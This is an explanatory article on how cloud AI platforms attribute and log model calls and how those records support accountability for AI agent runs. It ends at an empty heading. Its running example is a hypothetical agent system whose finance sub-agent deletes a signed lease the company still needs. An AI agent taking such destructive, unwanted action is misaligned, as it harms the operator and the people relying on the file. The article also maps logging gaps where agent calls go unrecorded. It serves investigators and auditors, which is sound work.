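# Per-request usage attribution in cloud AI platforms and the accountability of AI agent runs

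## What an agent run is and why its model calls are recorded

Per-request usage attribution is a feature of cloud AI platforms that links each AI model call to the person, team or program that made it. The company that serves the model, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or OpenAI, is the provider. Providers commonly charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of a word. A provider has to count the tokens in every call to bill correctly, and it has to keep some record of where each call came from so that a large customer can divide the bill among its departments.

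Cloud AI platforms built per-request usage attribution to divide bills. Many calls now come from agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. An agent's operator is the organisation or person that runs it and holds the account with the provider. So when an agent does something its operator didn't want, the billing records may also help to show what happened.

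### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and outputs text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and requests no more tool calls.

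GitHub gives a small example in its documentation for Copilot, its coding agent. In the first model call, the model requests a search of the code. In the next two, it requests specific files that the search found, and in the fourth it writes the answer and the loop ends. Real tasks can go on much longer. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

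The model emits a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments, and other software, usually the operator's, does the work. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A request to delete a file and the deletion itself are therefore separate events, often on separate machines, and the first can happen without the second because the software may refuse or the command may fail. However, Anthropic runs a handful of tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the operator can then set off several searches before any response comes back, so a count of requests can understate the number of steps.

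Codex also resends the whole conversation with every call, because its requests are stateless, meaning that the provider's server doesn't have to remember earlier ones. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If the first prompt has p tokens and each round adds d more, then n calls send np + dn(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. For example, if the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each round adds 500, the provider receives 590,000 input tokens over 40 calls, although the final prompt has only 24,500. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated computation by reusing the results for the unchanged opening of a prompt.

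The repetition is convenient for an investigator because the last prompt contains nearly everything that came before it. But a long conversation can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Before that happens, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. After that, an investigator needs the records of the early calls to see the early steps.

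An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop, including any sub-agents it starts. One run may thus contain several simultaneous loops, each with its own conversation. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs, across its teams, accounts and providers.

### A deleted file

Suppose an operations manager asks an agent to tidy up a company's cloud storage. This orchestrating agent divides the work and starts three sub-agents, one each for the marketing, engineering and finance folders. Each sub-agent has a tool that can delete files. All four agents call the same hosted model through the same account. The next morning, someone in finance finds that a signed lease the company still needs is gone.

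An investigator would start with questions like these:

1. Which run deleted the file? The company may have had dozens of agents at work that night, and an old clean-up script with no model in it could have done the same damage.
2. On whose authority did it act? The manager asked for a tidy-up, the orchestrating agent turned that into instructions for the finance sub-agent, and the deletion may have gone through under the credentials of a service account that belongs to neither.
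3. What did the model receive? It may have had an instruction to spare signed documents, or a file list that wrongly marked the lease as a duplicate.
4. What did the model ask for? A request to delete one named file is a different mistake from a request to delete everything older than five years.
5. What did the software execute? The command that ran may differ from the one in the model's response.

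*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises almost the same question: who is accountable if one agent asks another to delete a file and the second one does it? It proposes logging every exchange between agents with the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. This log would do much to establish who passed what to whom, but it wouldn't settle which people or organisations should answer for the result.

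A log can also mislead by starting too late. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call, but not A's part or how the add-on came to be used. In the storage case, a log like this would suggest that the finance sub-agent was at fault, even though it may have followed its instructions perfectly and the error may lie in what the orchestrating agent wrote or what the manager typed.

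### Why the provider's door is a good place to look

An operator could keep records in many places, including the agent's own software, the machine it runs on and the storage system it changes, but each depends on somebody having set up logging there in a form that fits with the rest. Provider egress is the point where a model call leaves the operator's systems for the provider's endpoint (the network address that accepts requests). Its advantage is that an agent using a hosted model has to pass through it between steps, because every tool result must go back to the model before the model can choose what comes next. Even if three different teams had written the three sub-agents in three programming languages, their calls would all cross this point, where the provider already counts tokens.

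Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, build a method for tracing agents on the fact that model calls pass through the vendor, which logs them against an account, even though the operator may control the prompts, tools and machines. Their method assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account of each call for a limited time, but real providers need not keep all of it by default. Many agents' calls do pass through a vendor, because operators of capable agents tend to rent their models. Renting spares them the cost and engineering of hosting and gives them immediate access to the strongest models. The same applies to open-source models when another company serves them.

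The provider can't see the operator's side, which includes the tools, the machine on which the agent runs, and whatever the operator's software did to a text before sending it. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, no calls go to a provider. Provider egress is therefore a good place to find out what the model received and what it asked for, but not what the software executed. The next call normally includes the tool's output, so the provider may well hold a line stating that the lease file was successfully removed, but the operator's software wrote that line and the provider did not observe the removal.

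Someone affected by an agent run can see what it did to their systems, but not where it came from. Chocron and colleagues cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that the attack came from. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

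### Metering, attribution and accountability

People tend to run these three words together, and a good deal of confusion about what usage records can do comes from that.

Metering, which is as old as the cloud business, counts what a call consumed, chiefly its input and output tokens. In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mell and Grance (2011) list "measured service" among the five essential characteristics of cloud computing and note that metering typically serves to charge customers for what they use. For the storage company, metering would show how many tokens its account used overnight, but not whether the agents had saved the lease or deleted it.

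Attribution means linking a call to an identity, a team, an application or a run. The tools for this have become much finer because customers needed to divide costs. AWS (2012) introduced reports that split a bill by tags, such as department names, which customers could attach to servers and storage. Before that, AWS admitted on its blog, a company whose departments all shared one account didn't get the information it needed to divide the costs, and some customers spent several hours a month doing it. The problem returned with hosted models. AWS says that costs on Bedrock, its service for these models, appeared as one aggregate line, and that customers opened a separate account for each team to get around this. In 2024 AWS added tags for a department, team or application (*Amazon Bedrock announces support for cost allocation tags on inference profiles*). By 2026 customers could also split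 usage by the caller's identity and label single requests across more of the service (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*). The labels on single requests don't appear on the bill, because AWS writes them only to the invocation log, the provider's record of each model call. Dollar amounts are available only as daily totals at best (*Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*).

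With good labels, the company could link the overnight tokens to the tidy-up run, and perhaps to the finance sub-agent. It would then know whose calls they were, but nobody would yet have had to explain them.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a public administration paper by Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and may face consequences. The forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. Bovens holds that openness alone isn't accountability, because publishing information doesn't guarantee that any particular body will examine it. He also traces the word back to bookkeeping, citing the count of property that William I demanded of English landholders in 1085. That count served royal government as well as taxation, so there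 is an old precedent for billing records becoming a means of control.

For the deleted lease, it seems more useful to treat the operator, rather than the agent, as the actor. Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind, and a run that ended last night can't appear before anyone or bear a consequence. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition of accountability to AI itself and complains that in too many cases people can't question today's AI or discuss things with it, let alone sanction it. The investigator could give the old conversation back to the model and ask for its reasons, but the reply would be new text from a new call and would not necessarily match whatever produced the deletion.

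Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. "Auditability" means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and "auditing" is the work of reconstructing what happened. Their definition leaves out the forum's power to impose consequences, which Bovens considers essential, but it helps in working out what a record has to contain. Suppose the company has a rule that an agent may delete a finance file only after a person approves. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the sub-agent broke the rule, no matter how many calls were logged. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. A record of token counts alone may cover every call and still let an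 auditor answer almost no question about conduct.

Accountability for the lease therefore needs a record of what happened, a party who has to answer for it, and someone entitled to ask. Metering supplies part of the record by showing when calls took place, how large they were and on which account. Attribution can narrow the search for the responsible party. Neither gives the finance department or the landlord a right to question anyone.

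*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly addresses who should hold the record. It asks the developers of agents to build the logging and the organisations that deploy them to configure and protect it. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that starts and directs them, responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations. The storage company may fill all these roles itself. If it rents the orchestration as a service, the provider would be responsible for keeping the four agents' records together, and the investigator's access to them might depend on the contract.

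## What Amazon Bedrock records about one model call

A model call on Amazon Bedrock can leave traces in the bill, in the invocation log and in CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs activity in a customer's account. Suppose the storage company with the missing lease runs its agents on Bedrock. This section follows the call in which the model generated the request for the finance sub-agent's software to delete the file.

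Bedrock accepts calls at two endpoints, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. Both run models on the same engine and charge the same price per token, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. They differ in their request formats, their features, and what they record. The finance sub-agent's call goes to `bedrock-runtime`, which AWS now recommends for new applications.

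### Attaching labels to the call

The company's software can attach request metadata to the call. Each label has a key and a value, such as `agent` and `finance`, and the way to attach it depends on the operation. Converse, which has one request format for many models, takes the labels in a field of the request body called `requestMetadata`. InvokeModel takes a body in the model's own format, so the labels travel outside it in an HTTP header, a line of information that precedes the body:

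`X-Amzn-Bedrock-Request-Metadata: {"run": "tidy-0914", "agent": "finance"}`

Both operations have streaming versions, which return the response piece by piece and take labels in the same way.

According to AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging*, a call can carry up to 16 labels, with at most 256 characters in each key and each value. That allows about 8,000 characters in total, far more than a run identifier needs. Bedrock rejects a call that breaks these limits but accepts one with no labels, so a developer who forgets to add them may not find out until somebody needs them.

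Bedrock also rejects a signed InvokeModel call if the signature doesn't cover the metadata header. Many callers sign their requests with AWS's Signature Version 4, which proves that the sender holds a secret key. AWS's own libraries include the header in the signature where they offer request metadata as a parameter, but teams that build requests by hand have to include it themselves.

AWS advises customers to prefer keys with few possible values, such as team or environment, because usage is easy to total under them. It suggests session or trace identifiers only for customers who need to trace individual calls. Anyone investigating an agent run needs to do this, since the label `finance` would appear on every tidy-up the finance sub-agent ever did. AWS also warns against putting personal information in the labels, although its sample code labels a call with a user's email address. A meaningless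 run identifier avoids the problem, provided the company keeps a separate list of who started each run.

Converse and its streaming version have accepted labels since their launch. On 20 May 2026, AWS extended the feature to InvokeModel and its streaming version. The `bedrock-runtime` endpoint currently also accepts calls in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, and AWS attributes usage for those by caller identity only, although it had announced that customers could label calls across the entire endpoint. AWS's comparison of its attribution methods doesn't list OpenAI's Chat Completions format or Anthropic's Messages format as taking labels either. AWS advertises that a customer can move an OpenAI-based program to Bedrock by changing only the address and the key. An agent moved this way may have no means of labelling its calls.

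### The log entry, field by field

If the company has switched on invocation logging, Bedrock writes an entry for the call. The table below follows the format in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, with invented values for the finance sub-agent.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schemaType`, `schemaVersion` | ModelInvocationLog, 1.0 | AWS | Format of the entry |
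| `timestamp` | 2026-09-14T02:17:41Z | AWS | Time of the call |
| `accountId` | 123456789012 | AWS | Account that made the call |
| `region` | us-east-1 | AWS | AWS Region that received the call |
| `requestId` | 7c1e-4a90 (shortened) | AWS | Unique identifier of the call |
| `operation` | Converse | AWS | Operation that the caller used |
| `modelId` | us.anthropic.claude-opus-4-8 | AWS | Model or inference profile that the caller chose |
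| `identity.arn` | assumed-role/StorageAgents/finance (shortened) | AWS | Caller identity |
| `requestMetadata` | run: tidy-0914, agent: finance | Caller | Labels |
| `input.inputBodyJson` | Instructions, file list and earlier steps | AWS, copying the request | What the caller sent to the model |
| `input.inputTokenCount` | 14,500 | AWS | Size of the input |
| `output.outputBodyJson` | Request to delete one named file | AWS, copying the response | What the model returned |
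| `output.outputTokenCount` | 85 | AWS | Size of the output |

AWS tells customers that Bedrock fills in every field except `requestMetadata`. Bedrock does write those fields, but it copies some of the values from what the operator's software supplied. That software composed the input and, when it obtained its credentials, chose the session name `finance`, which is the last part of the caller identity. AWS generates the time, the request identifier and the token counts.

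The format has no field for the run, the agent that started the current agent, or a human approval, so the company would have to put those in its labels. Labels don't work well for approvals because the software attaches labels when it sends the call, and a person can approve a deletion only after the model has returned a request for it. The approval could appear in the labels of the next call at the earliest.

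Two points about the log format remain unclear. AWS states on its request metadata page that each entry also includes counts of the tokens read from and written to the prompt cache, but its field list for the log doesn't include them. These counts matter for the cost of agents that resend their conversations. AWS also doesn't specify what is logged when a caller uses the Responses API to continue a stored conversation. The caller names the previous response instead of resending the text, so the request contains only the new material. The log entry may have the whole conversation or only the new part. If it has only the new part, an investigator who reads just the last entry could miss a good deal.

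Bedrock delivers the entries to CloudWatch Logs (a searchable log service), S3 (AWS's file storage), or both. In S3, they arrive in compressed batches. The company could use a short query to rank its callers by tokens used or to find every call labeled `tidy-0914`.

### Caller identity

The identity in the log entry comes from AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls users, roles and their permissions. Bedrock captures it for every call, and the caller doesn't have to change any code, according to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*. How much it reveals depends on how the caller signs in. AWS gives examples for the main cases:

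- An IAM user appears by name, as in `user/alice`.
- An API key appears as the IAM user behind it, with a name such as `user/BedrockAPIKey-234s`. This identifies the key, but not the person or program that used it.
- A program that takes on a role, a set of permissions that it holds temporarily, appears under the name of the role and of its session.
- An employee who signs in through the company's own login system also appears under a role. In AWS's example the employee's email address serves as the session name.

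The storage company's four agents could easily run under one role. If they also shared a session, every log entry would show the same identity and only the labels could distinguish them. The company could give each run, or each sub-agent, its own session name, which would appear in the log even if a developer forgot the labels. AWS recommends this for telling users apart, and it should work as well for runs. AWS warns against requesting new credentials for every call, because this can exceed the limits of the service that issues them, but an agent can reuse one set throughout its session. A gateway that calls Bedrock for many users needs a similar arrangement, because Bedrock otherwise records only the gateway's role.

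Customers can also divide their Bedrock bill by the IAM user or role that made the calls. AWS introduced this for the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint on 9 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*, 2026) and extended it to the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint on 11 August (*Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026).

A customer can put up to 50 tags on a user or role, for example to identify a team or cost centre. Software that takes on a role can also pass session tags, which override any permanent tags with the same key. A session tag stays the same for every call in the session and goes only to the billing data. If the storage company put the run identifier in a session tag, its accountants could use it, but it would not appear in the invocation log, which does include the session name.

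The company has to set all this up beforehand. Only the account that pays for the whole organisation can activate the tags. They can take up to 24 hours to appear, and AWS doesn't apply them to earlier costs, so tags activated the morning after the deletion wouldn't cover the night before. The untagged identity is in a separate column of AWS's detailed cost report, called `line_item_iam_principal` in AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation*. Customers have to select an option to get that column, and AWS tells those with an older export of the report to create a new one.

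### How the five mechanisms compare

Bedrock has three other ways to divide usage, all of which group calls by application or workload. With an application inference profile, the program calls a named profile instead of the model directly, and AWS assigns the cost to the profile's tags. Each profile covers one model, so an application that uses five models needs five profiles. A project on `bedrock-mantle` can cover many models. Workspaces there work similarly for calls in Anthropic's format. The table follows AWS's published comparison of all five methods.

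| Mechanism | What it attributes usage to | Finest detail | Where the data lands | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller identity | IAM user or role, with any tags | Dollars per usage type per day | Billing tools and cost reports | Both |
| Application inference profile | Tags on the profile | Dollars per usage type per day | Billing tools and cost reports | `bedrock-runtime` |
| Project | Tags on the project | Dollars per usage type per day | Billing tools and cost reports | `bedrock-mantle` |
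| Workspace | Project tags, through a workspace header | Dollars per usage type per day | Billing tools and cost reports | `bedrock-mantle` |
| Request metadata | Labels on the single call | Token counts for each call | Invocation log only | `bedrock-runtime` |

A usage type combines the Region, the model and whether the tokens are input or output. One line of the bill might give the cost of all the input that one role sent to one model in one Region on one day. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* describes cost reports that group costs by the hour or the day, which is slightly finer than the table, but no report has a line for a single call.

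In the earlier example of an agent that resends its conversation, suppose the finance sub-agent made 40 calls with 590,000 input tokens in total. The log would have 40 entries, but the bill might combine them into one line for input and another for output. If the other agents used the same identity and model on the same day, those lines would include their costs as well.

The company could still estimate the sub-agent's cost by multiplying the token counts in the log by the price per token. At $15 per million input tokens, the placeholder rate in AWS's sample query, the input would cost $8.85. The customer has to keep the price list up to date, and the estimate leaves out discounts, spending commitments and batch prices unless the customer adds them.

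AWS contradicts itself on whether a customer can get the exact cost of a call by matching the log to the bill. It recommends joining the two on the request identifier in its page on request metadata, but says on the same page that the cost reports don't include that identifier. AWS confirms in its answers to customers that the identifier is missing, and recommends matching totals by model and usage type instead.

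For each call it logs, Bedrock writes an invocation log entry with the caller and the token counts, even if the request has no metadata labels. A company that never labelled anything could therefore still see which role made each logged call. Labels are needed to record information Bedrock doesn't have, such as which task the agent was working on.

### How entries go missing

Invocation logging is off until the customer turns it on, and the setting applies to a single Region, a geographic group of data centres. A company with agents in three Regions has to turn it on in each one and choose a log destination in the same account and Region. If the finance sub-agent had run in a Region where logging was off, the call would still have succeeded, but Bedrock would not have logged the text or the labels.

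When logging is on, Bedrock still logs calls without labels, and a customer can't make it reject them. AWS notes that its tag policies, which organisations use to enforce consistent tags, apply to resources but not to calls. It suggests adding the labels in shared client software or in a gateway. The shared software works for agents that use it, but a team that writes its own client can omit the labels without noticing.

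The customer also chooses which kinds of content to log: text, images, video and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image). If an agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots and the customer didn't select images, an investigator may have the model's request to click on something but not the screenshot that prompted it.

A log entry can hold a request body and a response body of up to 100 KB each. Bedrock stores anything larger as a separate object in S3 and puts a reference to it in the entry. The last of the sub-agent's 40 prompts, with 24,500 tokens, would be about 98 KB at a rough average of four characters per token, and a few more rounds would take it over the limit. An investigator would most like to read these late prompts, but they would be missing for anyone with access only to the log entries.

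A customer who sends the log to CloudWatch has to specify an S3 location for these large bodies. AWS doesn't explain what happens to them otherwise. Without one, the log probably lacks the text of the longest calls, so a company that relies on it would do well to test this before an incident.

### What CloudTrail records

CloudTrail can provide a record of model calls even if the company never turned on invocation logging. AWS enables it on every new account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists InvokeModel, Converse and their streaming versions among the operations that CloudTrail logs by default. The console shows only recent events, so a company that wants a lasting record has to create a trail, which delivers the events to S3.

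A CloudTrail event includes the caller's identity, the time, the model and a request identifier. It also includes the request's source IP address and the client software that sent it, which the invocation log's format lacks. AWS's sample event has no prompt, response or labels. An investigator could use such events to establish that the role `StorageAgents` called a certain model 40 times between 2 and 3 a.m., and from which address, but not that any of the calls concerned a lease.

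For a streaming call, Bedrock adds a second event when the response ends, because the number of tokens isn't known until then. This event also gives the Region where the model ran, which can differ from the Region that recorded the call if the caller lets AWS route requests between Regions. In AWS's example, a Region in the western United States recorded the call and one in the east ran the model, which took in 18,694 tokens and produced 356. The second event has the same name, caller and address as the first, so only the event type distinguishes them, and an analyst who counts both will double the number of calls. If the trail also collects data events, an optional category for high-volume activity, it receives a copy of each event, so one call produces four. The completion event includes the original call's request identifier, which analysts can use to match the two.

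Customers can also have CloudTrail record the decisions of Guardrails, Bedrock's content filters, as data events, which cost extra. An event might show that a filter found an email address in the input and blocked it. If several guardrails checked the same call, the event lists a result for each but doesn't identify which guardrail produced which result, and AWS warns customers not to infer this from the order of the results.

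### The endpoint without an invocation log

Bedrock writes no invocation log for calls to `bedrock-mantle`, even in a Region where the customer has turned logging on. A customer reported the missing calls on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, and the accepted answer called this a known limitation. AWS still documents the limitation, but it now states that the log includes Responses and Chat Completions calls on the other endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, whereas the re:Post answer had restricted the log to the InvokeModel and Converse families.

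CloudTrail supplies some of the missing information, but on `bedrock-mantle` it treats inference as a data event. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that customers must turn on logging for these events and pay for it. Companies that already monitor Bedrock activity must also update their search filters, because these events have a different source name and the old filters will silently miss them.

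A company that pays for the CloudTrail events gets more than the comparison of the five mechanisms suggests. This endpoint doesn't support request metadata, but the Responses and Chat Completions formats have their own `metadata` field, which CloudTrail copies word for word into the event. If the company put a run identifier in that field, each call's event would include the run, the caller identity and the project. AWS's sample event has no token counts or prompt text. For calls in Anthropic's Messages format, AWS lists the model, the output limit and the streaming setting among the logged parameters, but no labels.

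An investigator may also be able to recover the text of a Responses call from Bedrock, which stores these responses by default and lets the caller retrieve them by identifier. If a later call continues the conversation, its CloudTrail event includes the previous response's identifier, which the investigator could use to request the stored text. However, the caller can delete stored responses through the same interface, so they aren't a reliable substitute for a log.

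CloudWatch also has metrics for traffic on this endpoint, which AWS introduced on 1 June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*, 2026). They track activity over time, so they are useful for noticing a burst of calls at night but not for reading any one call.

The missing log affects ordinary customers too, because AWS used to recommend `bedrock-mantle` for new applications. It changed its advice on 15 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, and now recommends `bedrock-runtime`. The reasons it gives include Guardrails and routing between Regions, but not the invocation log. AWS adds that applications on `bedrock-mantle` don't need to change. A company that followed the earlier advice and left its applications on `bedrock-mantle` may therefore be running agents whose calls never appear in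 its invocation log.

Some of these agents can't move, because only `bedrock-mantle` offers certain models, background calls, and tools that AWS runs on its own servers, such as web search. The company can use permissions to keep its other agents off that endpoint. AWS requires a separate permission, `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, to run a model through it. If the storage company withheld that permission from the `StorageAgents` role, the finance sub-agent could call models only through `bedrock-runtime`, where the invocation log is available.

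## What other platforms and gateways record

The storage company's investigator would have had different records if the company had rented its model somewhere other than Bedrock. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all count tokens, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports give only totals, and of the four, only Google's logs can include the customer's own labels.

The table covers Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models), Google's Vertex AI, and the APIs that OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly. According to LiteLLM's *VertexAI [Gemini]*, part of the documentation for a gateway program, Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, but only the brand changed.

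| Question | Azure OpenAI | Vertex AI | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which identity does the platform record by itself? | Microsoft sign-in ID, but nothing for API keys | Caller, in an optional audit log that may redact it | Project, user and API key | Workspace, API key, user or service account |
| Which labels can one request carry? | No label field in the request log | Up to 64 for Google's models, 32 for other companies' models | A `metadata` field, which the usage report leaves out | One opaque `user_id`, which the usage report leaves out |
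| Does the customer get a row per call? | Yes, in optional logs | Yes, in optional logs | Totals per minute, hour or day | Totals per minute, hour or day |
| Can the customer log prompts and responses? | Yes, through Azure's gateway | Yes, in a database table | Not in the usage report, though the Responses format allows storage | Not in the usage report |
| What is on by default? | Totals by model and deployment | Totals by model | Usage totals | Usage totals |

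### Who made the call

Azure's request log used to do almost nothing to identify who made a request. In a test described on the Azure blog Journey of the Geek (2023), the blogger signed in with a program's own identity instead of an API key, hoping the log would include that identity. It didn't, though it gave the time, a success code and three of the four numbers in the caller's IP address. In January 2024, the blogger added that log entries now included an ID from Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system.

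Red Canary, a security company, points out that Azure's log doesn't record an identity for calls made with an API key, and that attackers prefer to steal keys because they work until somebody regenerates them. A sample log record in Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*, dated April 2024, has an empty field for the caller's ID. If the four storage agents shared a key, the log wouldn't show which one made a call, so each would need its own Entra ID identity.

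Google's audit log records who did what and when, but customers have to enable the category that covers model use, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Google may also redact the identities of some callers. The list of audited operations in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* includes `rawPredict`, the method for Anthropic's Claude models, but not `generateContent`, the usual method for Google's own Gemini models. It isn't clear whether the list is incomplete or Google doesn't audit those calls. A company that runs agents on Gemini can check by making a test call and looking for it in the log.

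OpenAI and Anthropic report usage as totals that customers can group by identity, such as user or API key. The example in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* leaves the project, user and key empty because the customer hadn't asked to group usage by them. The grouping options in Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* include the API key, the workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), the user and the service account, but not the run or the request.

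Anthropic's usage records don't always identify a key or account that the customer created. Calls from the playground on its website have no API key, and some sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent, appear under a service account that Anthropic manages. An investigator who didn't know this could easily mistake that account for an intruder's.

### Labels that reach the log, the bill or neither

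Google offers more than Amazon here, because a label on a single request can reach the bill. Google Cloud's *Custom metadata labels* describes two kinds. A request label goes to the billing system and, for Google's own models, also to a log of request metadata. A header label goes only to that log, which the customer has to turn on. The company could identify the tidy-up run with one extra header:

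`x-goog-agent-platform-observability-label-run: tidy-0914`

The resulting log entry would include the label and the call's token counts. A request label would also work at first, but Google allows each request label key only 1,000 different values over the life of the billing account, and may drop the key without notice after that. A company with 40 runs a night would reach that limit in 25 days. Google doesn't include this limit among those it lists for header labels, so it seems sensible to record the team in a request label and the run in a header label.

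Claude models on Vertex AI need both kinds if the company wants labels on the bill and in the log, because their request labels never reach the log. There are several other ways to lose a label on Google's platform:

- If the company has bought reserved capacity, Google ignores its request labels.
- If a request has more than 32 eligible headers, Google keeps the first 32 in alphabetical order and drops the rest.
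- If the call goes to a Mistral model, the header labels aren't recorded anywhere, because Google writes no metadata log entry for it.

The calls succeed in all three cases, and the company gets no error message. Bedrock at least rejects a call with too many labels.

Anthropic accepts a single label, `user_id`. According to *Class AnthropicMetadata*, a page in the documentation of the LangChain4j programming library, the label should be an opaque value, such as a random identifier, and Anthropic may use it to help detect abuse. An operator could put a run identifier there, but couldn't group the usage report by it. The label might help Anthropic's staff investigate a run, but it wouldn't help the storage company much.

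OpenAI has a similar gap. Its request formats have a `metadata` field, but OpenAI's *Usage* lists only project, user, API key and model as ways to group usage.

### Rows and totals

OpenAI's sample report covers about six and a half hours and gives totals of 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens. If the finance sub-agent's 40 calls were among the 470, nobody could pick them out from these totals. Anthropic's version doesn't include the number of requests.

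Customers of both companies can reduce the problem by giving each agent its own key and asking for totals by the minute. The storage company would then know when the finance sub-agent was active and how many tokens it used in each minute. Anthropic also reports cached and uncached input separately, and cached input should rise as an agent resends a growing conversation. Using a new key for every run would give totals for each run, but would be a lot of trouble for runs that last a few minutes.

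According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, the figures usually appear within five minutes of a call, so they could trigger an alert while a runaway agent is still working. Costs are available only by the day. Anthropic now calls this interface legacy and recommends the newer Usage and Cost Analytics API.

Azure and Google can both produce a log row for each call. Elastic's sample from Azure includes the request's duration (102 milliseconds), the lengths of the request and response, and an identifier for matching the request to other records. Azure customers use a diagnostic setting to choose where to send such logs, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Microsoft also lists an optional log category, `AzureOpenAIRequestUsage`, but doesn't describe its fields.

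Without any of these logs, an Azure customer still gets token totals for each minute. Azure can split these totals by deployment (the customer's own named copy of a model) but not by caller. The storage company could create a separate deployment for each agent to get totals for each one without changing its logging. Microsoft's list of metrics includes a field called `RunId`, but only for metrics about rewards and actions, not tokens.

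The records depend on where a company buys the model as well as on who made it. A Claude call on Bedrock can produce an invocation log entry, and one on Vertex AI can produce a metadata log entry. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic gets the usage totals. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, and it sends customers of that service to Anthropic's usage pages and API for their token counts.

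### Prompts and responses

Google can save full requests and responses for Gemini and Claude models in BigQuery, its database service. Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes a table with one row per logged call, including the model and the time. The table has no column for the caller, so an investigator would also need the audit log and might have to match the two by time and model. For Gemini calls, the saved request should contain any request labels, because they are part of its body.

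This logging is off by default. The customer enables it separately for each model and location, and chooses what fraction of calls to log. Suppose the storage company logs 10% of calls to save money, and the finance sub-agent asks to delete the lease in the 30th of its 40 calls. If Google picks calls independently, the log has a 98.5% chance of including at least one call from the run, but only a 10% chance of including the one in which the model asked for the deletion.

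The investigator's chances are much better if the agent resends its conversation with each call. Calls 31 to 40 would then repeat the deletion request in their input, so the log needs to contain only one of 11 calls, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. Those are still poor odds for a company that wants to explain what happened to a particular file. Sampling is fine for estimating costs, but an audit trail should include every call.

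Google doesn't record a request and response that together exceed 10 MB. Plain text would reach this limit at about 2.5 million tokens, so screenshots and video are much more likely to exceed it than long conversations.

Azure's ordinary request log doesn't include prompts or responses. Elastic describes how customers can get them from API Management, Azure's own gateway. Journey of the Geek's *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist* explains that customers must turn on the log first in the gateway's diagnostic settings and then for the particular API.

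The usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no conversation text. With OpenAI's Responses format, an operator may be able to retrieve a stored response. Otherwise, the operator has to save the conversations itself, either in each agent's software or in a gateway that all the agents use.

### The caller behind a gateway

A gateway is a proxy that receives model calls from many of an organisation's users or agents and forwards them to the provider with its own credentials. It is a convenient place to add a run identifier to every call. But if the storage company put one in front of Bedrock, every log entry would show the gateway's role as the caller identity, whichever of the four agents had made the call.

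AWS gives two remedies. The gateway can assume its role separately for each user, with the user's name as the session name, so that a call for Alice appears under a caller identity ending in `alice`. Or it can keep a single session and put the user's name in each call's request metadata.

Each session's name appears in CloudTrail and the cost report as well as the invocation log, so it is recorded even when invocation logging is off. Request metadata appears only in the invocation log, but it can change from one call to the next. For agents, it makes sense to use the session name to identify the agent and the metadata to identify the run. AWS recommends a similar combination for gateways with many users, using separate sessions to divide the bill and metadata to examine single prompts.

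### A worked configuration

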